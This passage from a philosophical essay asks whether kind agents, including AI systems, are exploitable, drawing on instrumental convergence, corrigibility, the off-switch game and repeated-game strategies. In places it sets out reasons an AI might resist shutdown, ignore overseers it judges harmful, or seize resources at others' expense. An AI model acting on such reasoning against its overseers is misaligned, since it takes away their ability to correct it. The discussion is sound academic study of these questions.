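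Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since then. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of them had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8% of violent campaigns.

Critics doubt that nonviolence explains the difference. People may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak, in which case those campaigns would have done better anyway. The dataset also classifies campaigns by their main method, and many classified as nonviolent included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) studied 103 countries that were not democracies and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. If riots helped some of these campaigns to succeed, their success is not good evidence for strict pacifism.

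The figures are also weak evidence about an agent acting alone. A government needs people to work, pay taxes and obey orders, so a large enough crowd can hurt it by refusing, but a robber in an empty street needs only his victim's wallet. Most of the people in these campaigns were probably not strict pacifists either, and their opponents could not be sure that they would stay peaceful. Someone known to reject all violence cannot deter an attacker by threatening to hit back, even if the threat alone would have prevented the attack. Refusing violence therefore does not make people defenceless in general, but it can leave a lone pacifist defenceless.

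Some religious traditions go beyond pacifism. In Luke's gospel, Jesus tells his followers to give to everyone who asks, and not to demand back what others take. In *The Kingdom of God Is Within You*, Tolstoy read the command not to resist evil as forbidding all use of force, including by police and courts. Taken literally, these teachings amount to nearly all of the first premise, and a doctor who followed them would have to pay her neighbour.

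None of the other accounts requires unconditional kindness. Strict pacifism supports the ban on harming people, at least by violence, and Kant's ban on lying supports a similar ban on deception. But consequentialists, contractualists and virtue ethicists all think that whether to help or trust someone depends on the circumstances, and so does Kant, except on lying. The premise is therefore true on a few demanding views of morality and false on most of the others. People who hold those demanding views often also believe that God will make up for what they lose. Those who don't believe this have to accept that exploiters may ruin them.

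## Whether kind goals give an agent reasons to protect itself

Most moral theories allow a perfect agent to refuse an exploiter. The main reply to the objection is the stronger claim that kind goals themselves give the agent reasons to refuse. This claim draws on lists of things that help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early list in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, act rationally, preserve their goals, guard against false signs of success, protect themselves and gather resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies, which he called drives.

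Bostrom adopted the idea but avoided the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that an agent might have to fight. Nobody has a drive to fill in tax returns, but most people do it because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

### What a kind agent needs

Bostrom's list has five items: survival, stable final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He doesn't assume that the agent is selfish when he argues for any of them, so we can apply each argument to an agent whose only final goal is other people's welfare.

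An agent with kind goals can usually do more good if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to refuse anyone who asks it to ruin itself for a small benefit. This reason disappears if a successor with the same goals would do the work just as well. Bostrom thinks that for a software agent, which can copy itself, keeping its goals matters more than keeping any particular copy running.

Stable goals protect an agent against manipulation. Suppose a flatterer spends months trying to persuade a doctor that his comfort matters more than her patients' health. If she can see where the conversations are leading, she has a reason to end them, because she would treat fewer patients if he succeeded. This reason applies only to final goals, and she should still change her mind about which drug works best. Acting on it can also do harm, since an agent that shuts out every argument about its goals cannot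 correct a moral mistake. Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes want to change its final goals. For example, it might want to become more compassionate, or make keeping its promises a final goal so that others can rely on them.

Better thinking protects against lies. If the doctor cares about her patients' health and not just about reports of it, she has a reason to notice when the reports are fake. How carefully she should check depends on how honest the people around her are. Bostrom points out that someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money to a bookmaker who offers bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Someone who never bets has little reason to fix those beliefs. Similarly, a kind agent can be trusting among honest people but should become more careful as fraud becomes more common.

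Technology lets an agent do more with the same resources. With a shared record of requests, the doctor might see that her neighbour has told the same story at five other clinics, and a secure payment system would make it harder to steal from her.

An agent can use resources for treatment, and Bostrom adds that it can also use them for backups and defences. Resources also protect against unfair deals. The hiker in the desert could have refused the seller's price if she had been carrying a spare bottle of water.

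### A fraudster asks for the whole budget

Suppose an AI agent runs a charity that pays for cataract operations. It has $1,000,000, each operation costs $100, and its only final goal is to save as many people's sight as possible. A man writes that his hospital can do the operations for $50 each, but that it will close tonight unless the agent sends him the whole budget. He is a fraudster and there is no hospital. The agent doesn't know this, but it thinks there is only a 10% chance he is telling the truth.

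If the agent keeps the money, it can pay for 10,000 operations. If it sends the money, it has a 0.1 probability of paying for 20,000 operations and otherwise pays for none, which is 2,000 on average, so it refuses. It would send the money only if it thought the man was more likely to be honest than not.

The case for refusing is stronger when the charity's survival is at stake. Suppose donors will give another $1,000,000 in each of the next nine years, but only if this year's money reaches patients. Refusing leads to 100,000 operations over ten years. Sending the money leads to 110,000 if the man is honest and none if he is lying, so the agent should send it only if it is more than about 91% sure he is honest.

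The agent may also be able to check the man's story. In the one-year case, suppose it can spend $1,000 to find out before tonight whether the hospital exists. The remaining $999,000 will pay for 19,980 operations there if it does, or 9,990 at the usual price if it doesn't. The average is 10,989 operations, 989 more than the agent would fund by refusing outright. A kind agent therefore has a reason to investigate the story rather than just ignore the man.

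Next, the fraudster asks the agent to change its goal so that his comfort counts as much as the eyesight of a thousand people. The agent can predict that it would then pay for fewer operations, so it has a reason to refuse this too.

But he can do better by exaggerating. If he says his hospital can operate for $1 a head, the budget would pay for a million operations. At a 10% chance of honesty, sending the money would then fund 100,000 operations on average, ten times as many as keeping it. The agent will keep the money only if it thinks the chance he is telling the truth is below 1%. It has good reason to believe large claims less than small ones, since a liar can name any figure he likes. But if its doubts grow more slowly than his claims, he can always name a figure large enough to get the money.

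A selfish agent in charge of the same account would have thrown the fraudster's letter away. Kindness gives the agent a reason to protect the budget, but the fraudster also appeals to that kindness. The reply that kind goals give an agent reasons to protect itself therefore works in this case only if the agent is good at judging evidence, which kind goals do not guarantee.

### Having a reason and acting on it

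Bostrom argues that because certain things would be useful to agents, agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that this does not follow. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take, and he might fail. Self-protection has drawbacks too. If the doctor has already given her neighbour $6,000, she would like it back, but not enough to spend $20,000 on a lawsuit.

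Gallow then asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its desires and assumed they were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that for any two options, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. When there are three or more options, he identifies three biases that make the agent more likely to choose some than others.

One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. In one illustration, an agent with three options is about 38% likely to choose the one that leaves least to chance and about 29% likely to choose the one that leaves most.

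Another bias is towards options that lead to more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered five prizes one at a time and can take only one. If it has no more reason to want one prize than another, the chance that it likes the first best is one in five, so it will probably pass up the first. This differs from a bias towards survival. Gallow describes an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which, if it survives, it faces the same choice again. All else equal, an agent with random desires may well choose to play, because playing leads to more choices.

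The third bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. It can keep its desires and get *a*, keep them and get *b*, or change them and get *a*, and it may care about whether its desires change as well as about what it gets. If it is equally likely to value any of these three results most, there is a two in three chance that its favourite is one in which it keeps its desires. Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival, better thinking, better technology or resources.

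This weakens the opening section's argument that anyone who accepts Bostrom's warning about an agent that calculates pi has accepted much of the case for a kind agent's self-protection. If Gallow is right, there is less reason to accept the warning. But the reply doesn't depend on a claim about random desires. We know what the charity's agent wants and that operations cost money, so it has a reason to protect its budget even if most possible agents have no use for one.

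Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of Bostrom's view. He describes an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about, where each result is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every result that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually fits this description, because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which has roughly the same effect as being dead. Free information fits it too, since the agent can always ignore what it learns.

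Normally, an agent that keeps its money today can still give it away tomorrow, so keeping it leaves more options open. The deadline in the fraudster's letter is meant to remove this advantage. If the hospital really closes tonight, waiting also closes off an option, and neither choice keeps every option that the other does. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, and that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power unless we know its goals. He thinks the convergence thesis is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and few victims of fraud have such a chance.

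What an agent has reason to do may also depend on the alternatives. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that if promoting a goal means making it more likely, we have to ask "more likely than what?" In his example, whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This gives us no reason to fear Brett unless those are his only options. Likewise, the doctor has a reason to refuse her neighbour rather than give him all her savings, but it doesn't follow that she should refuse him rather than give him $50 and the address of a debt adviser. Sharadin also thinks that convergent reasons to gather extreme amounts of resources are probably very weak, if they exist at all.

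Other motives can outweigh a reason to resist. Thorstad (2024) says in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A kind agent has even more of these motives. For example, the doctor might not report her neighbour to the police if his children would then go into care.

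Finally, an agent may have a decisive reason to resist and still give in, perhaps out of habit or because it does not notice what is happening. Since the first month, the doctor has had a good reason to stop paying. The reply establishes that she would be making a mistake by her own standard if she kept paying, and people often make such mistakes. A morally perfect agent that aims at the best results would not knowingly make them, but it could still lose money to a lie it had no way to detect.

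### Agents moved by virtues or rules

So far we have assumed that the agent wants to bring about certain outcomes. In a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven agents?*, Matt MacDermott considers an agent that can predict and plan as well as any other, but uses these abilities to live up to virtues such as honesty or generosity. He suggests that most virtues might not give an agent a reason to seek power, because they tend to be about how one acts more than about the state of the world.

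If he is right, such an agent may also have less reason to protect itself. Suppose an honest agent learns that a hacker plans to rewrite it tomorrow so that it will tell lies. If it wants there to be as much honesty as possible, it has a reason to stop him, perhaps even by lying to him today. If it only wants to act honestly, it will not lie to him, because preventing tomorrow's lies would not make today's lie honest. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes this as the difference between promoting a value, which is what Bostrom's arguments are about, and honouring it.

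Some virtues and rules require self-protection. Aristotle's generous man looks after his property because he needs it to give to others. A doctor who is loyal to her patients has to keep her clinic open, and a just doctor won't let her neighbour take money meant for her patients. These reasons come from the virtues themselves, so they don't depend on the claim that almost every goal requires resources. An agent whose only virtue is never refusing a request has no such reasons.

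Most people who seem good are moved by both outcomes and virtues. A good doctor, for example, wants her patients to get well and also wants to be honest with them. Wanting them to get well gives her a reason to protect herself, while honesty limits how she can do it.

### AI systems that accept correction

Some people want to build AI systems that would not protect themselves from their own operators. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its operators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible system lets its operators shut it down or change its goals, and does not deceive them to prevent this. It is an exception to two items on Bostrom's list, survival and stable goals. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for such exceptions, since a designer can explicitly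 counteract a drive.

A corrigible system need not obey every request. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 allows them to refuse to take part in something they find wrong, but not to use deception or sabotage, or to resist shutdown. If the charity's agent worked like this, it could refuse the fraudster and still let its operators switch it off.

A corrigible agent would be exploitable in another way, because anyone who gained control of the off switch could use it against the charity. The fraudster might do better to pose as one of the operators than as the director of a hospital. The agent therefore needs a reliable way to tell who has the right to correct it, and it has no defence if those people are exploiters themselves.

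Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent unsure about what is good can have a reason of its own to accept shutdown. Suppose the charity's agent wants to try a new treatment that it thinks has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it lets a well-informed and well-meaning doctor decide whether to stop it, she will allow the treatment only when it does good, so the average result is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

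This reason to accept correction depends on the overseer. If she wanted to harm patients and stopped only the good treatments, the average result would be −4, and the agent would do better to ignore her. The reason also disappears if the agent is already certain that the treatment works. So kind goals can support accepting correction from some people and resisting it from others. If designers make a system accept correction whatever it believes about its overseers, it loses some of its protection against harmful overseers. In return, the overseers can protect against its mistakes about what is good, because it can no longer ignore them.

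Researchers also disagree about how strongly agents would resist shutdown by default. Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, showed that in certain models most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open, and argued that agents would therefore tend to avoid being shut down. In these models, shutdown is often a single state that the agent can never leave. In reply, Thorstad replaces this state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent cannot return. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland. If so, people could easily get them out of the way. If the agents would instead see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, it was a mistake to infer their choices from the number of states.

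He adds that if an agent had to choose between shutdown and permanently taking power away from humanity, the true moral values would clearly favour shutdown. On this view, a morally perfect agent would let people switch it off in at least some cases without needing special training.

### When self-protection stops being kind

Critics can also object that the reply proves too much. If kind goals give an agent reasons to gather resources, guard its goals and remove threats, it may end up treating the people in its way as badly as a selfish agent would. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mentions an AI system that might kidnap people to use as test subjects because its goal is to cure cancer.

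Their own model divides the universe into regions and assumes that the agent wants the highest total value across all of them. The agent will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever it can put the resources to better use elsewhere, and it will strip a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. For example, suppose that ruining a village would lose the agent at most 100 units of value, and that the village's water would produce 150 units in a city. If the agent has no better way to get the water, it will take the village's, even though it cares about the villagers.

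Thorstad objects that the result is neither surprising nor particularly threatening in itself, since most people sometimes move resources around. The designers could also give a high weight to the region where people live, so that the agent would prefer to bring resources into it. This addresses the worry that an agent might not care enough about humanity as a whole, but it does not help the villagers if the city is in the same region.

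Sharadin's argument offers another solution. Extreme wealth is more useful than no wealth for almost any goal, but it is often no more useful than moderate wealth. A man who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million. If the doctor only wants to keep her clinic open, she needs enough money to pay her bills and refuse her neighbour, and has no reason to take over the town. But an agent that wants to help everyone can nearly always help one more person if it has more money, so the kinder it is, in the sense of caring about more people, the harder it is to say when it has enough.

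Others think that good conduct is useful for almost any goal. Mark Waser claimed in 2008 that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", meaning that intelligent agents tend to move towards ethical behavior from many different starting points. He argued that cooperation and trade, like resources, help with most goals. If he is right, a powerful agent would have little reason to mistreat those in its way, and good agents would have fewer clever exploiters to worry about.

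Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that in their model, agents trade only while they gain more by trading than they could by force. Bostrom similarly warns that an agent that cooperates because this helps it calculate pi will stop as soon as it expects to get more decimals by destroying humanity. Waser's argument is therefore most convincing where agents are roughly equal in strength and expect to need each other again. It gives much less assurance to people who have nothing a powerful agent would trade for.

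A kind agent's own goals give it a reason not to harm the people in its way. It may still decide that the harm is justified, especially if it is sure that it is right. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley (2019) conjectured that powerful agents will almost always try to disable or disempower other agents if they are certain of their objectives and those objectives have no upper limit. He also conjectured that powerful agents that are uncertain about their objectives will not do so unless the others are likely to threaten a wide range of the objectives the powerful agents might have.

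Eckersley did not prove these conjectures, but they suggest that a good agent could resist exploiters without treating everyone else as an obstacle. Suppose the charity's agent is unsure whether it should care most about saving sight, reducing pain or respecting people's choices. A thief who takes its whole budget threatens all three goals, so the agent has a reason to stop him. A patient who turns down an operation conflicts only with the first, and she may be right. But money and land are useful for almost everything, so anyone who competes for them, even someone who has done nothing wrong, might count as a threat to a wide range of objectives.

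The agent therefore needs side-constraints as well as uncertainty. Side-constraints are moral limits on what an agent may do to achieve its goals, however good the goals are. Thorstad lists them among the familiar ways to stop an agent from making terrible trade-offs, along with giving priority to the worst off and avoiding large risks. Under a constraint against harming the innocent, the agent may not take the village's water even if the city would gain more than the village loses. Constraints can also protect exploiters. For example, the doctor may not poison her neighbour to save the $1,000 a month.

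Act consequentialists reject side-constraints as basic moral rules. If they are right, a morally perfect agent would take the water whenever doing so really was best, and the villagers could complain that it was unkind, but not that it acted wrongly. But an agent that knows it can misjudge what is best has a reason to act as if it had such constraints, at least where the harm would be severe and irreversible.

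Constraints make an agent less dangerous, but they can also make it easier to exploit. If the neighbour learns that the doctor will never do anything that might hurt a child, he can bring his son when he comes to ask for money. She can still say no. But if he takes the cash box while holding the boy, she may have to let him go.

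## Nice strategies that resist exploitation

A kind agent can have reasons to resist an exploiter while accepting moral limits on how it does so. Game theory can help show when such limited resistance works and what the agent loses by using it.

The objection looks most convincing in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. An agent that cares about the sum of both payoffs will cooperate even with a defector, and by its own standard this is not a mistake. But if the agent will meet the same opponent again, its choice now may affect what the opponent does later.

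### Playing the same opponent again

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made a strategy called tit for tat famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit for tat is what Axelrod calls a nice strategy, meaning one that is never the first to defect. If the doctor had played tit for tat, she would have given her neighbour $1,000 once and, when he did not pay it back, kept the other $5,000.

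The table shows each row player's score over 200 rounds against each column player, using the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Tit for tat | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| **Tit for tat** | 600 | 600 | 199 |
| **Constant defector** | 1,000 | 204 | 200 |

Tit for tat loses only the first round to a constant defector, which finishes with 204 points instead of the 1,000 it would have scored against an unconditional cooperator.

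Suppose that a fraction *p* of a large population plays tit for tat, the rest always defect, and players meet at random. A tit-for-tat player scores 600*p* + 199(1 − *p*) on average, and a defector scores 204*p* + 200(1 − *p*). Tit for tat does better once *p* is above 1/397, or about 0.25%. The threshold is this low because tit for tat scores only one point less than a defector does against defectors, but almost 400 more against tit-for-tat players. If unconditional cooperators replace the tit-for-tat players, they score 600*p* and the defectors score 1,000*p* + 200(1 − *p*), which is always more.

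A selfish opponent who knows that he is facing tit for tat has to compare what he gains by defecting now with what he loses later. Let *w* be the weight he gives to a point in the next round compared with a point in this one. It is below 1 if he is impatient or if the game might end. He has three plans worth considering:

- If he always cooperates, he gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*).
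- If he alternates between defecting and cooperating, he gets 5 and 0 in turn, which adds up to 5/(1 − *w*²).
- If he always defects, he gets 5 once and 1 from then on, which adds up to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

When *w* is 0.9, the plans are worth 30, about 26.3 and 14, so he cooperates. When *w* is 0.6, they are worth 7.5, about 7.8 and 6.5, so he alternates. Cooperating is at least as good as the other plans when *w* is 2/3 or more, and Axelrod proves that more complicated plans do no better.

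So if a selfish opponent is patient enough, tit for tat raises the total from 5 points a round to 6. The agent that counts only the sum therefore has a reason to punish defection, even though it cares equally about the defector and itself.

Punishing someone who never reforms lowers the two players' combined payoff. Over 200 rounds against a constant defector, tit for tat produces a combined 403, while giving in produces 1,000. Against a selfish player who responds, tit for tat produces 1,200 and giving in again produces 1,000. Choosing tit for tat over giving in therefore gains 200 if the opponent responds and loses 597 if not, so the agent should choose it only if it thinks the chance of a response is above about 75%.

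The agent could reduce the possible loss by refusing for ten rounds and then giving in permanently if nothing changes. But a selfish opponent who expects this can gain by holding out. He gets 1 point a round instead of 3, so he loses 20 points over the ten rounds. After that he gets 5 a round instead of 3, so he recovers the loss in another ten rounds and comes out ahead from then on. The agent would do better if it could make a commitment, meaning a binding and visible policy that it will follow even when it would rather not. A commitment to keep refusing removes a selfish opponent's reason to hold out, but if the opponent cannot change, the agent keeps losing 3 points of total value a round.

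These calculations leave out the effects on other people. Axelrod argues that unconditional cooperation also hurts innocent bystanders, because an exploiter who succeeds once goes on to meet other people. If the doctor's refusal would stop her neighbour from trying the same thing at five other clinics, she should be willing to refuse him even if she doubts he will ever treat her better.

### Axelrod's tournaments

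Axelrod invited game theorists to write computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. Fourteen people entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, the simplest entry, which won with an average of 504 points a game. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

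Axelrod published these results and held a second tournament, which attracted 62 entries from six countries. This time each game had a small chance of ending after every round, so that nobody could plan to defect in the last round. All the entrants knew that tit for tat had won before, but only Rapoport submitted it, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

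Tit for tat never defects more often than its opponent, so it cannot outscore that opponent in a single game. It still won both tournaments. Other strategies sometimes beat it by a few points, but they lost hundreds in long runs of retaliation against each other.

The program Harrington shows why exploiting the weak may not last. It was the only program in the top fifteen of the second tournament that was not nice. Axelrod simulated successive generations in which programs that scored well became more common. Harrington spread for about two hundred generations by taking points from programs it could exploit. As those programs died out, it had fewer to exploit, and by the thousandth generation it had died out too.

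Being slower to retaliate can be a mistake. A program that defected only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament, and the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second. It came 24th, partly because of an entry called Tester. Tester defects in the first round to test whether the other player retaliates. If so, Tester cooperates and then plays tit for tat. If not, it soon starts defecting in every other round. Maynard Smith's program never faced two defections in a row, so it never retaliated. It averaged about 1.5 points a round, while Tester averaged about 4.

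Tit for tat's success depended partly on which other programs people entered. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, a later Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology study of 195 strategies, found that many that had excelled in Axelrod's tournaments failed against more varied opponents. The winners were still nice and reciprocated, but were also clever, adaptable and slightly envious. So there is good evidence that a nice strategy can do well among exploiters, though a good agent may need something more flexible than tit for tat.

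### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. One entry in the first tournament, Joss, played like tit for tat except that it defected 10% of the time when the other player had just cooperated. In its game against tit for tat, Joss first defected in the sixth round. Tit for tat retaliated in the seventh, Joss retaliated in the eighth, and they kept alternating until Joss made another unprovoked defection in round 25. From then on both defected every time. They ended with 236 and 241 points, when they could have had 600 each by cooperating throughout.

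The same thing happens if the defection is an accident. When two tit-for-tat players each make an occasional random mistake, they end up spending a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. Each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, for a combined total of 4.5. An agent that counts the sum would rank this below one player exploiting the other, which yields a total of 5.

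One remedy is to forgive some defections at random. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes research which found that these "generous" versions of tit for tat are more stable than the strict version when players make mistakes, because forgiveness keeps one mistake from setting off repeated retaliation. But too much forgiveness invites exploitation. A player who defects once gains 2 points, since he gets 5 instead of 3. If the agent retaliates in the next round while he cooperates, he loses 3 points. If the agent forgives a quarter of defections, he loses 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 points on average, which is more than he gained. If it forgives half, he loses only 1.5, so he still gains by defecting. A kind agent can therefore forgive up to one defection in three without giving a patient, selfish opponent a reason to defect. Axelrod suggested that returning nine-tenths of a tit for a tat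 might be better than returning all of it.

### Extortion and generosity

A more subtle exploiter cooperates just often enough to be worth tolerating. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a class of strategies that can do this. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that these strategies depend only on the previous round but can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average payoffs.

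An extortionate strategy guarantees its player a fixed multiple of whatever the opponent gains above the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1 in our table. Suppose the multiple is three. One strategy that achieves this chooses whether to cooperate as follows:

- after both cooperated, with probability 11/13;
- after it cooperated and the opponent defected, with probability 1/2;
- after it defected and the opponent cooperated, with probability 7/26;
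- after both defected, never.

Someone who always cooperates with this extortioner gets about 1.91 points a round, while the extortioner gets about 3.73. Compared with mutual defection, the cooperator gains about 0.91 and the extortioner gains three times as much. A player who always defects against the extortioner ends up with 1. The more a player cooperates, the better he does, so a selfish player who learns from experience will come to cooperate every time.

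The selfish player gives in for his own sake, so his exploitation doesn't come from being good. Tit for tat resists by keeping the two players' average payoffs equal in the long run, and the only equal payoffs that the extortioner's rule allows are 1 and 1. But resistance lowers their combined payoff from about 5.64 to 2. As with constant defection, a kind agent has reason to accept this loss only if the extortioner will change or others will benefit.

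People often refuse extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than the generous players did, because people would not cooperate fully with them. By holding back, people reduced their own payoffs, but they reduced the extortioners' payoffs more.

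*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result for longer games in which people knew they were playing against a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people see little point in punishing a program to change its behavior. If so, an extortioner who can convince others that he will never change is in a strong position, even among people who care about fairness.

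In 2013, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied a kinder, generous version of these strategies. The generous player measures both players' payoffs against the 3 points each gets from mutual cooperation, and accepts a larger share of any shortfall. If that share is twice the opponent's and the opponent averages 2.5, half a point short, the generous player averages 2. The generous player never does better than the opponent, but the opponent still has no reason to defect. He can't average more than 3, because the generous player would then also have to average more than 3, and the two payoffs never add up to more than 6.

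Against a constant defector, this generous player cooperates in two rounds out of nine. It averages 0.78 points per round, and the defector averages 1.89, much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies do well in large evolving populations and that extortionate ones do not last. Two extortioners who meet average only 1 point each, so extortion becomes less profitable as it spreads.

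### Punishing free riders in a group

In a group, a player who stops cooperating hurts everyone, including those who have done nothing wrong. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes that a single player also has very little control over the others in a large group. It helps to be able to punish only the free riders, who benefit without contributing.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people would pay for this. They put participants in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens in each of ten periods. Participants could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid every member of the group 0.4 tokens for each token put in. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one she put in, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each got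 32 tokens. If three did and the fourth kept all of his, he got 44 and the others got 24 each.

In one condition, participants saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the other person's income for that period. The first point cost the punisher 1 token and later points cost more, with ten points costing 30 tokens in total. In the example above, if each of the three contributors pays 1 token to give the free rider one point, he drops from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing.

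If people cared only about their own money, nobody would contribute, and nobody would pay to punish a person they were unlikely to meet again. Without punishment, this prediction was roughly right by the last period, when between 53% and 75% of participants contributed nothing and the rest contributed little. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the tokens. In the groups whose members stayed together, 82.5% of participants contributed all their tokens in the last period. People also punished free riders when the groups changed at random every period, although any improvement in the free riders' behavior would mostly benefit strangers.

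Fehr and Gächter think anger drives this punishment. An agent with kind goals could punish without anger, because the people a free rider meets next may gain many times the tokens it spends on punishing him. But when Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran a similar experiment with groups around the world, some participants punished people who had contributed more than they had. Where this is common, a good agent that gives generously risks being punished.

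### Recognising who will cooperate

The strategies so far depend on seeing what others have done. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people could also cooperate in a single encounter if they could read each other's dispositions. He compares straightforward maximisers, who always do what gets them the most, with constrained maximisers. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and acts in her own interest with everyone else.

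If everyone's disposition were obvious, constrained maximisers would get 3 points with each other and 1 with everyone else, while straightforward maximisers would always get 1. If dispositions were completely hidden, cheats could pass as honest. Gauthier thinks real people are somewhere in between, so others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

Using our payoffs, let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser manages to cheat a constrained one. Otherwise both players defect and get 1. If a fraction *r* of the population are constrained maximisers, the average scores are:

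- constrained maximiser: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4*rq*

The constrained maximiser does better when *p*/*q* is greater than 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*). In a population with equal numbers of each, *p* must be more than 2.5 times *q*. For example, if *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If straightforward maximisers become twice as good at fooling people, so that *q* rises to 0.4, they do better, averaging 1.8 against 1.6. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, *p* must be more than 6.5 times *q*, so good people have to be much better judges of character when they are rare.

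Gauthier wanted to show that even people who care only about their own interests would be rational to become constrained maximisers. Critics reply that a person who merely seems to be one would do better still, and that even if having a disposition benefits someone, it may not be rational to act on it when they would gain more by cheating. A morally perfect agent already has moral reasons not to cheat, so it does not need Gauthier's argument as a motive. His calculation is still useful to it because it shows how often such an agent can misjudge people before exploiters start to do better than it does.

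The philosopher Peter Danielson took this further in *Artificial Morality* (1992), in which he wrote simple players as computer programs that could examine each other's principles before choosing. He pointed out that a conditional cooperator also cooperates with someone who would have cooperated anyway, giving up an easy gain. His alternative, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only when that is necessary to get the other player to cooperate. It therefore cooperates with other reciprocal cooperators and exploits unconditional cooperators.

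### FairBot and PrudentBot

Suppose two programs play a single round and each can read the other's source code. A simple approach is to cooperate only with exact copies of oneself. Nobody can exploit a program that does this, but as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the two defect against each other. Another approach is to run the other program and see what it does. But if both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

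Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) solve this problem with mathematical proofs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the rules of arithmetic it uses never prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

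It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Suppose a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. The argument for two FairBots, A and B, goes as follows:

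1. By its design, A cooperates if there is a proof that B cooperates, and B cooperates if there is a proof that A cooperates.
2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
3. The system can prove step 2 just by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each program finds the proof it needs, and they cooperate.

This works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages. But if each program instead cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, the same reasoning would lead both to defect.

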